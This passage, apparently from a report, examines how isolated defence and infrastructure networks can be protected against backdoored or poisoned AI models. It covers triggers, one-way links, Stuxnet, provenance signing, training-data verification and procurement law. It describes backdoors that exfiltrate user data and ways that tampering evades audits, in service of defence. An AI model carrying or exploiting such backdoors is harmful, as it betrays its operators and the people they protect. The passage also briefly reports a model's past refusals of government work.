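Most of the triggers that matter in defence and infrastructure don't arrive over the internet. Isolation would reliably keep out only one of the seven hypothetical triggers listed earlier for military and infrastructure systems, the marker in network traffic. A painted pattern, radio interference or a heat wave would still reach the sensors, and an analyst inside the network would still type the name of the ship. If analysts import foreign news articles, an attacker can also publish the trigger phrase in one and wait for them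 to import it.

Isolation helps most against attacks that need a connection to the attacker. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, planted backdoors in AI agents that could search the web and look up information they had stored about users. When ordinary professional vocabulary, such as the name of a dementia drug, triggered the backdoor, the agent collected the user's details and sent them to the attacker's server in what looked like a normal search request. The server's reply could then steer the conversation towards details the attacker still lacked.

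On an isolated network, that request wouldn't reach the attacker, and the attacker couldn't reply. Isolation would also block the two agent backdoors described earlier, one that downloaded an attacker's program and one that sent out a file of passwords. But a backdoor that makes a model weaken code, miss a tank or recommend the wrong target would work just as well, because its effect happens inside the network.

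### How data and updates cross the boundary

No useful network stays completely closed. A targeting system needs new maps and imagery, a plant needs software updates, and both need replacement models from time to time.

An isolated network can send or receive data through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. In the optical version, the sending side has a light source but no detector, and the receiving side has a detector but no light source, so the hardware can't carry anything back. Because the receiver can't request lost data again, the sender has to repeat data or add error correction.

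The direction of a one-way link determines which attack it stops. A power plant can use an outward link to send readings to its head office, and nobody at the office, or in control of its computers, can send commands to the plant through that link. An intelligence network can use an inward link to take in documents without letting secrets out by the same route. The inward link does not stop poisoned data, because its purpose is to bring in outside data. An operator that installs one link in each direction has a two-way channel again, though it is slower and easier to inspect.

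At an inspection point, software and staff check files before they enter the network. Malware scanners can catch a credential stealer in a loading script, and a person can read a prompt template. Staff can also convert documents to simpler formats, which strips out hidden code. A digital signature can confirm that a model file is the one the supplier released, but not that the model is clean. The inspection point is also the sensible place to run backdoor detectors. They have the same weaknesses there as elsewhere, but an operator that imports one model a month can investigate each alarm far more thoroughly than a public hub with millions.

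Staff also carry files into isolated networks on discs, USB drives and laptops. This is often the least controlled route, because a technician who urgently needs to fix a machine may not wait for the files to be inspected.

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of malicious code reaching an isolated plant. It got into Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on removable media or contractors' equipment. It spread through many other computers but did physical damage only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial controllers. There it changed the speed of the centrifuges and showed the operators normal readings. Stuxnet was ordinary malware, not a poisoned model, but it went through the same four steps. The attackers didn't have to send a command to start the sabotage, because the plant's own equipment triggered it.

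### Commercial models on classified networks

The US armed forces now run commercial models on isolated networks on a large scale. On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department, which also calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports that the agreements cover Impact Level 6, for information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7, for highly restricted data. The stated purposes are to combine data, understand the situation and support decisions, according to Noury's *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (2026).

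A commercial language model goes onto an isolated network only after its supplier has finished pretraining it. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, notes that these models learn partly from publicly available information. Anyone who could plant text on the public web before the training cut-off therefore had some chance of influencing a model that now runs on a secret network.

The list of eight leaves out Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon had been using on classified systems. In March the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute was over contract terms, although the name of the designation suggests a fear of tampering. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the department demanded access for "all lawful purposes". The two sides are still in court.

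The replacement of Anthropic's models gives a rough idea of how long it takes to remove a suspect model. On 10 September, some six months after the designation, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A department that had found a backdoor would presumably move faster, or switch the model off and accept the disruption. But Michael also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, and a department without an alternative can't switch its model off quickly.

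### Training on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train versions of their models on classified data (The Decoder, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*). At the time, language models on classified networks could read secret documents while answering a question but were not trained on them. Under the plan, the training would take place in an accredited data centre, using a copy of the model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon intended to test the process first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

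The department says the May agreements are about deploying models, and in September Michael spoke about replacing one supplier's models with those of others. Neither account indicates that training on classified data has begun.

Such training would create a second opportunity for insertion, this time inside the isolated network. Classified information can still be false, because an enemy can stage or falsify the intercepted messages, captured documents, agents' reports and satellite pictures of foreign equipment that secret archives contain. A country that puts reflectors on its tanks whenever satellites pass overhead would be poisoning a classified dataset from outside. Cleared staff who select or label the material could poison the data more precisely.

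The training would also change what a backdoor could expose. A system that retrieves documents can check each user's permissions before showing anything. Brian Raymond, head of the data company Unstructured, says in The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* that this limits analysts to what their job allows. Training instead mixes the information into the weights, which have no separate permission for each fact. A backdoor could then make the model reveal secrets, without using the internet at any stage, to a user who knew the trigger but lacked the clearance.

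As in the experiments on coding agents, the extra training might weaken a careless attacker's backdoor, though it would probably do much less against one built to survive further training. The trial run on commercial satellite images would show whether the training improves the model, but it would reveal a backdoor only if the images happened to contain the trigger.

### Separating AI from the controls of a plant

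The main official advice for utilities and factories is the voluntary *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in December 2025 with other US agencies and partners in six countries.

The Purdue model divides a plant into levels. Sensors, motors and valves are at level 0, the controllers that operate them at level 1, supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. AI models that predict faults or detect anomalies typically work at the lower levels. Language models usually belong at the top, where they may analyse data exported from the plant.

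CISA and its partners recommend that the plant push data out to the AI instead of letting the AI log in and fetch it. Data that must reach the business network should go one way and pass through a staging buffer, a temporary store whose traffic the operator records and reviews. An attacker who takes over the AI system then has no permanent path to the pumps and valves.

The AI's advice is useful only if it gets back to the plant, and people often carry it there. The guidance gives the example of a model that predicts failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead, and warns that the company might replace parts too early. An attacker would probably prefer the opposite error, in which the model reports that a failing generator is healthy. The maintenance team would then leave the generator running, even if the one-way link worked perfectly.

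Separation also does little against the sensor attack that Kravchik and colleagues studied, because the false readings come from inside the plant.

Suppliers can also weaken the separation. Some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. CISA and its partners advise operators to ask whether a product can run on site without the supplier's cloud, to require a list of its software components, and to keep the right to disable its AI features. The advice is sensible, though a small water company may have little power to insist on these terms.

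### What isolation costs

Models on isolated networks tend to fall behind the latest public releases. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (Holland & Knight, 2026), an account by a US law firm, describes a January 2026 strategy memo that wants the latest models in military use within 30 days of their public release. That target is hard to reconcile with careful testing, the stage at which an inspector might find a backdoor. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that even for unclassified work, the Pentagon approved a version of ChatGPT only after "months of security testing".

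One official told Vincent that work that takes 20 minutes on a home computer with a commercial AI model would take four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, and the official was mainly complaining that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, lacks features such as the ability to build agents. But it shows why staff may be tempted to move work to an outside system, which would defeat the purpose of a closed one.

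Security fixes arrive late as well. An operator that imports software every three months could run a version of PyTorch with a known flaw for up to three months after its maintainers fix it. But delay can also protect. The fake PyTorch component of 2022 was available for less than a week, so waiting a week before importing any new release would have kept it out. Waiting works against malicious code that many outsiders install and examine, but is much less effective against a dormant backdoor in a model's weights, which could go unnoticed for years.

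Fewer outsiders can examine a model once it is on a secret network. Independent researchers can test the public version, but their results may not apply to one that the supplier has since tuned for military use. Users who notice odd behaviour can't post about it to find out whether others have seen it too. Elected representatives may also know little. In its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (July 2026), Senator Warren's office raised the issue of what the department tells Congress and the public about how it uses these tools.

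The hardest harm to measure is false confidence. Staff may trust an answer more because it appeared on a secret system, even if the model behind it learned from the public web. Managers may also skip tests for poisoning because they consider the network closed. In the case of the Chinese ship, the report was wrong even though it was properly formatted and analysts had a secret network and secret intelligence.

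### Containing a wrong output

Isolation does little to block the effect step, so operators need other ways to stop a wrong output from causing harm. The best of these work even if no one knows the model has a backdoor.

Independent sensors can expose false data about the plant. If flow meters show pumps adding 50 litres a second to a water tank with a floor area of 20 square metres, and customers drawing 30, the level should rise by 1 millimetre a second. If the level sensor shows the tank emptying, either the sensor or the flow meters must be wrong. CISA and its partners suggest checking an AI's output against vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or against what staff can see and hear.

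Checking one instrument against another fails if an attacker controls both, which is easier when they share a cabinet, a cable or a supplier. It also fails if the second reading goes through the same poisoned model, as when a vehicle combines its camera and radar in one network. In the Stuxnet attack, the operators' screens offered no independent check because they relied on the controllers that the malware had taken over.

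A second model can check the first, provided that the two don't fail together. Suppose each of n models misses a share p of hostile vehicles, and the ordinary misses are independent. Let s be the chance that all the models contain the same backdoor and the enemy uses its trigger. The chance that every model misses a vehicle is then

P(all miss) = s + (1 − s)·pⁿ

If two models each miss 5% of vehicles independently and share no backdoor, both miss the same vehicle 0.25% of the time. If a shared backdoor makes both models miss just 2% of vehicles, that figure rises to about 2.2%, nine times as high. Adding a third model with the same backdoor lowers it only to 2.0%, because extra models make coincidental misses rarer but don't prevent the misses the backdoor causes. Finding one model with a separate development history therefore helps more than adding several with the same one.

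Models with separate histories are hard to find, because two models may share a base model, a set of labelled pictures, synthetic data from the same teacher model, or the same web pages. The Pentagon's eight suppliers don't provide eight independent checks, since Amazon Web Services and Oracle are mainly cloud companies. Michael wants several models so that the armed forces can always use a leading one, which is a different aim from having the models check one another. Checking also produces more false alarms. If each of two models wrongly objects 5% of the time, independently, at least one will wrongly object in almost 10% of cases.

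Requiring a person to confirm an AI system's actions adds human judgement, which a backdoor in the model's weights cannot switch off. CISA and its partners advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also warn that when AI influences the controls directly, a problem can grow before operators notice it. Confirmation prevents little if it is requested only after, for example, a pump has been running for half an hour.

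Human confirmation is a weak check if the person sees only the model's summary or has to approve hundreds of targets a day. The same source may also have misled both the person and the model. Hershkovitz notes that analysts and AI systems both draw on Wikipedia, scientific papers and other public references, so a false entry can make the analyst agree with the machine. One official told Vincent that staff must run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The rule is meant to teach people to use the tools, but it could mean that nobody in the office forms an opinion without them. A better check would have one analyst reach a conclusion from the original evidence before seeing the model's answer.

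Physical interlocks work without software or human judgment. A float switch can cut power to the pumps when water reaches a set height, and a relief valve can open at a set pressure. If the tank has 2 metres of empty space above its normal level, it will overflow after about 33 minutes. A float switch half a metre below the rim would stop the pumps after 25 minutes, regardless of the model's recommendation.

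An interlock can only enforce limits that engineers anticipated. It won't stop a poisoned model from slowly wearing out a machine while staying within the permitted range, and it protects nothing while a maintenance crew has it disconnected. If staff can change its setting over the plant's network, an intruder may be able to as well. Interlocks are much better at blocking harmful actions than at preventing failures to act. A lock on a weapon can stop it from firing at a friendly vehicle, but it can't make an air-defence system detect a missile that its classifier has missed.

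The last resort is to run the system without AI. CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They also recommend that its emergency procedures include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI. Thresholds based on the model's measured performance are of limited use against a backdoor, because the model performs well until the trigger appears. Basing some thresholds on physical signs, such as a mismatch between readings from the flow meters and the level sensor, would be safer. Restoring the model from a backup may not help, because a backup made after the poisoning will contain the backdoor.

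According to the guidance, heavy reliance on AI can also erode the manual skills that staff need during a failure. Having too few staff may be an even bigger problem. The US Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had once taken 2,000. Going back to the old method at the same pace would take 2,000 people again, and they would all need training.

The tank's operator could test whether the written fallback plan works by switching off the AI without warning on an ordinary night and timing how long the shift takes to notice, find the right valve and bring the level under control. If that takes 40 minutes, the tank will overflow before the shift can stop it.

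## Recording and verifying where data and models come from

Staff who import a file into an isolated network need to know who made it and whether anyone has changed it since. The evidence usually consists of hashes, digital signatures, a log and a bill of materials.

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing one pixel of a picture gives a completely different hash, and finding another file with the same 256-bit hash would take about 10⁷⁷ guesses. For a dataset, the software hashes each file and then hashes the list of results:

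dataset hash = H( H(file 1), H(file 2), …, H(file n) )

An intruder who can replace a file may also be able to replace the hash stored beside it. A digital signature on the hash prevents this, because the intruder can't sign the new hash without the owner's secret key.

A log records every later change. To make it append-only, the software includes the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hashₙ = H( hashₙ₋₁, change n, signature n )

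In a hash-chained log, altering an old entry changes every hash after it. The log's owner could still write a false history and recompute all the hashes, so outsiders should keep copies of the latest one. A bill of materials lists the datasets, pretrained models and software libraries that went into a system, so an operator can check whether the system includes a component that turns out to be compromised.

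### Following one dataset through the checks

Suppose an army collects 50,000 drone pictures to train the soldier classifier. It hashes and signs the labelled set, logs each later change, and verifies the hash and signature just before training.

| Event | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| An intruder swaps one stored picture | Fails, because the hash no longer matches |
| An engineer crops a picture and signs the new version | Passes, and the log names the engineer |
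| A dishonest engineer adds a patch to a picture and signs it | Passes, and the log names the engineer |
| A contractor mislabels pictures before the army hashes them | Passes |
| The enemy stages a scene for the drone's camera | Passes |

The check misses the mislabelled and staged pictures because the attacker had finished with them before the army calculated the first hash. Provenance is evidence of origin and integrity, but it doesn't show that the content is benign.

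Records of where data came from still help after an attack is discovered. If the army learns that the contractor worked for the enemy, and its records show that he labelled 2,000 of the pictures, it can remove those and retrain on the other 48,000. It can also find every model trained on the pictures he labelled.

A signature is reliable only while the signer controls the key. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that attackers can use leaked keys to sign malicious files, and describes short-lived certificates as an emerging remedy. The signing system Sigstore uses such certificates. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore authenticates signers through an existing login service and keeps a transparency log of identities and signatures, which it checks when verifying a file.

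Short-lived certificates would not have helped in every case. Attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into the Ultralytics library during its automated build, so a build system that signed its own output would have signed the miner too.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025), which recommends ten practices for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors and infrastructure operators. The table adds the likely effect of each practice on poisoning.

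| Practice | Likely effect on poisoning |
|---|---|
| Use reliable sources and track provenance | Reduces the number of possible attackers and helps trace poison later |
| Verify integrity in storage and transport | Exposes changes made after the first hash |
| Sign the original data and every revision | Shows who made each change |
| Use trusted computing infrastructure | Makes tampering during processing harder |
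| Classify data and control access | Limits the insiders who can alter it |
| Encrypt data | Mostly protects secrecy |
| Store data on certified devices | Mostly protects secrecy |
| Use privacy-preserving techniques | Little, and training spread over many sites may admit new attackers |
| Delete data securely | None, and investigators may later need what the operator deleted |
| Keep reassessing the risks | Depends on what the assessors look for |

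The advice then covers three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, a change over time in the data that a working system receives. The agencies suggest that gradual changes probably indicate drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to mean an attack. An operator who followed this rule would mistake the experimental attack on the water tank's detector for drift, because the false readings moved by only a few centimetres at each retraining.

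The agencies also recommend adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues cast doubt on this, because extra clean data hardly helped unless the model trained on it after the poison. Developers can't easily arrange that order if they don't know where the poison is.

The agencies' demands for web data depend on how curators assembled the dataset. For lists of web addresses and snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia, the agencies largely repeat the defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed, including file hashes and a random copying order. They add that curators of such lists should download the files again from time to time and certify, to the best of their ability, that the dataset contained nothing malicious at publication.

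The agencies offer much less help with pages taken straight from a web crawl. Nobody curates these pages, and there is no trusted original to hash. One suggestion is to accept a picture and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. That would stop an attacker with one site, but a state with a network of sites could pass the test, and developers would lose genuine material that appears only once. The agencies advise organisations that can't vet crawled data not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists.

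When a ministry buys a pretrained model, the supplier has usually trained it on web-crawled data. The agencies want developers to certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised data, but a developer who had overlooked 250 poisoned documents could honestly sign that certificate. The agencies concede that they can't yet prescribe precise methods for filtering data at this scale, and they ask developers for evidence that their filters work.

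### What a signed model guarantees

A model is usually a folder of files, so signing only the weights isn't enough. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for listing the hash of every file and signing the list. The list can include the weights, settings, tokenizer and even datasets. The standard also works with an organisation's own keys or a private Sigstore server, so operators of isolated networks can use it without reaching a public log.

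If a signed list omits part of a model's download, an attacker can change that part without invalidating the signature. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings, which publishers often leave unsigned. Signing the whole bundle and checking the signature when the model runs would block the attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this. The malicious prompt templates that malspark found on Hugging Face were also in this often unsigned part of the download.

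According to CoSAI, a valid signature guarantees that nobody altered the files between signing and checking. Publishers should therefore sign a model as soon as training ends, since an insider could tamper with it before publication. Customers should check the signature again just before loading the model, though this check can't detect someone overwriting the weights in memory afterwards.

Publishers can also sign other claims, such as that a model came from a given process and inputs, or that it achieved a certain test score. A signature shows who made the claim but not whether it is true. CoSAI expects customers to decide whose claims to trust and to withdraw that trust from anyone who lies. This works reasonably well for companies that depend on repeat business, but it is weaker against a state that needs to deceive a buyer only once.

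Large model hubs have begun to adopt signing. CoSAI reports that Nvidia has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) adds that Google's Kaggle has integrated the same standard. CoSAI ranks this basic integrity check as the lowest of three maturity levels. At the next level, publishers link each model's signature to those of its base model and other components. At the highest, they attach structured records of how they made the model, and customers' software automatically rejects any model that breaks the customers' rules.

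### The copy that people run

Even if a developer signs a model, the customer may run a different version of it. To run a large model on modest hardware, users often download a quantized copy, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits, typically about four instead of 16. Someone other than the developer usually makes this copy, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it. That person could add a backdoor and sign the new file with a valid key.

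A customer could check the copy by repeating the rounding and comparing hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF model repositories on Hugging Face. None of the 198 that contained a model file recorded everything needed for this check, and all lacked a full record of the build environment, such as the compiler and processor type.

GGUF has no field for the build environment, so the result is less bad than it sounds. The source material was available for 148 of the 198. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight quantized files from four repositories, but the published descriptions weren't enough to reproduce any of the files of the most common type. The descriptions left out the exact rounding recipe for each part of the model and a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers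 and adds a third. After the researchers worked out both, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on one type of processor and five on another.

Without an exact match, a customer has to judge whether tampering caused the differences. Liu and Tsai found that tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could go unnoticed among ordinary differences between computers, and their statistical test did not detect a carefully targeted edit. They therefore recommend exact reproduction, which one compiler setting made possible on all the platforms they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Reproduction checks only the rounding step, so if the original weights contain a backdoor, a correctly rounded copy may contain it too.

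### Bills of materials for AI

An AI bill of materials could help a ministry choose two models that don't share an ancestor, or find out within an hour which of its systems contain a compromised library. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) tested whether public repositories hold enough information to produce such a bill, by running an automatic generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each.

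The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Even that overstates completeness, because 20 of the points are for basic fields, such as a serial number, that the generator always filled in.

| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Training datasets | 39% |
| Training settings | 25% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |

These figures measure how well developers document their models. The researchers generated the bills themselves, so the figures don't measure how many developers publish bills or how many buyers ask for them.

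For poisoning, the missing dataset information matters most, but adding it would only partly solve the problem. A bill of materials that lists "Common Crawl" doesn't identify which of its billions of pages the developer used or what those pages contained at the time. It would need a hash of the exact training set to do that. A dishonest supplier could also leave a dataset off the list. Erfan and colleagues mention a tool, AIBoMGen, that produces a signed bill during training, with hashes of the data and details of the environment. This is better than asking the supplier to fill in a form afterwards.

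### Proving which data produced the weights

A buyer with a signed list of training data still has to take the supplier's word that the list is complete. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a way to test that claim. In their method, the supplier gives an auditor the data, the training code and copies of the weights saved at different stages of training (checkpoints). Repeating the training would be too expensive, and small hardware differences would change the final weights anyway, so the auditor relies on cheaper checks.

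To stop the supplier from inventing a convenient dataset afterwards, a hash of the data determines the random starting weights and the order of the examples:

seed = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r )

Each d is a training example, and r is a 32-bit number the supplier may choose. Changing one character in one example would change the starting point and the order, which would no longer match the checkpoints. This method would also hamper the backdoor by Goldwasser and colleagues that depends on rigged random numbers.

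The auditor then looks for signs of memorisation:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on example d

This score is usually highest for a training example at the checkpoint just after the model trained on it, and falls later. If the supplier claims to have used some data at a certain stage but the score doesn't rise there, the claim is probably false. Checking 1% of the examples this way takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training run.

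The memorisation test can't detect data that the supplier left off the list, because the auditor doesn't know what to test. For that, the auditor has to retrain a segment between two checkpoints and compare the results:

error = distance between recomputed and reported weights / average distance the weights moved

Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model with 18 training segments. In one segment they secretly added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% programming code. The memorisation test missed both additions. But the weights moved further than usual in that segment, which would show an auditor where to look, and retraining then confirmed the discrepancy. Retraining one of the 18 segments takes about 5.6% of the original run's compute, on top of the 1.3%.

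A backdoor needs far less data than that. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents total 420,000 tokens, so they would all have fitted into one of the GPT-2 experiment's 18,000 training batches, which held 491,520 tokens each. Choi and colleagues say their method misses small additions of data and can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It also misses small direct edits to the weights and doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to train agents. The auditor also needs similar hardware and access to all of the supplier's secrets.

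### Recording every training step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer method meant to catch smaller additions. During training, software fingerprints the weights before and after each update, hashes the batch of data, and adds the result to a signed, append-only log. It then repeats a random sample of updates, 1% in the paper's tests, to check that the declared data produced the recorded changes. The buyer checks the log without having to see how the supplier trained the model.

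For a model with 2 billion parameters on two graphics processors, recording made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of secret additions at the sizes that earlier research had found effective for poisoning, but they spread the additions evenly over the run. This matters a lot. If k updates used undeclared data and the software repeats each update with probability p, the chance that it repeats at least one of them is

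1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Updates with undeclared data | Chance of detection when p = 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 250 | 92% |
| 500 | 99% |

Rerunning a 1% sample of training updates would probably catch an attacker who scattered 250 poisoned documents over 250 updates. If the attacker used only four batches, the same check would expose them only about 4% of the time. In the experiment on Pythia, four batches made entirely of poisoned passages were enough to teach the model to switch languages. A buyer worried about a few concentrated batches needs a much higher sampling rate, which costs more.

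The method also relies on a scrambled program that signs the log on the supplier's machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the supplier can't alter the program, imitate it or extract its code. This may be reasonable for an academic leaderboard, one of their intended uses, but a state-backed supplier could spend months reverse-engineering the program. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, would remove the need for this assumption, but they are usually too slow. One system takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, a 13-billion-parameter model would need up to about 22 minutes per update.

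Even a perfect proof would not rule out poison in the data a supplier declares. If a developer unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages, the proof would correctly confirm that those pages produced the weights. But a dishonest supplier could no longer leave poisoned data off the list, so a buyer could search for it, although the search might still miss clean-label pictures and traits hidden in unrelated text.

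### Duties in procurement law

Governments have started to write these concerns into purchasing rules. Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Defense Department to draw up a security framework for the AI it buys and to apply it to contractors. The framework must cover insider threats, tampering, and supply-chain risks, including data poisoning. Section 1532 bars AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from the department's systems.

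A ban on a named supplier depends on provenance, because a contractor has to know which other models descend from that supplier's models. A model's brand name may not reveal this, as with Composer 2.

The EU's AI Act classes AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk. Once the duties for such systems apply, their makers will have to record where training data came from and, where appropriate, take measures against poisoned data and poisoned pretrained components. But the act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so these duties would not cover an air-defence system, even if it used the same base model as a safety component in a waterworks.

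The UK relies on a voluntary code of practice for AI cybersecurity, published in 2025. It asks developers to publish hashes of the model components they share and to document how they obtained public training data.

US law also lets the government exclude a supplier as a "supply-chain risk", a term that two statutes define differently. Section 3252 of Title 10, which applies to the Defense Department, defines it as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert the system in order to spy on or degrade it. A deliberate backdoor would easily meet this definition. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers similar interference by "any person" and extends to other forms of manipulation.

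### The case against Anthropic

The Defense Department has used both laws against an AI developer. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that Anthropic received two letters in March 2026, one under each law. The letters followed the contract dispute over how the armed forces could use the company's model, Claude.

According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would refuse national-security work the Pentagon considered necessary and covered by the contract. The accusation was not that Claude contained a hidden trigger. Anthropic denied being a supply-chain risk. It also argued that the Title 41 power required malicious intent, that an immediate designation was not the only reasonable option,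 and that the government had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process.

The courts have split. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled the Title 10 designation "illegal and baseless". According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she found that it was retaliation for the company's public criticism and that the department's risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of the technology. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Title 41 designation by two votes to one. The majority held that this law depends on what a supplier does, regardless of its reasons. The judges said they did not dispute the conclusions of the California case.

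The majority's view of technical control could affect other suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited the model's past refusals of government requests, which Anthropic later resolved. Any company that trains and updates a model has the same kind of influence, so the outcome of a future case may depend on what the supplier has refused to do.

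Hashes and signatures could settle only part of such a dispute. A department that checks the hash of its deployed model and decides when to install updates can show that the stored files haven't changed since delivery, but not what the supplier trained the model to do before then.

By 13 November 2026, Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling. Unless the challenge succeeds, the Defense Department can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government.
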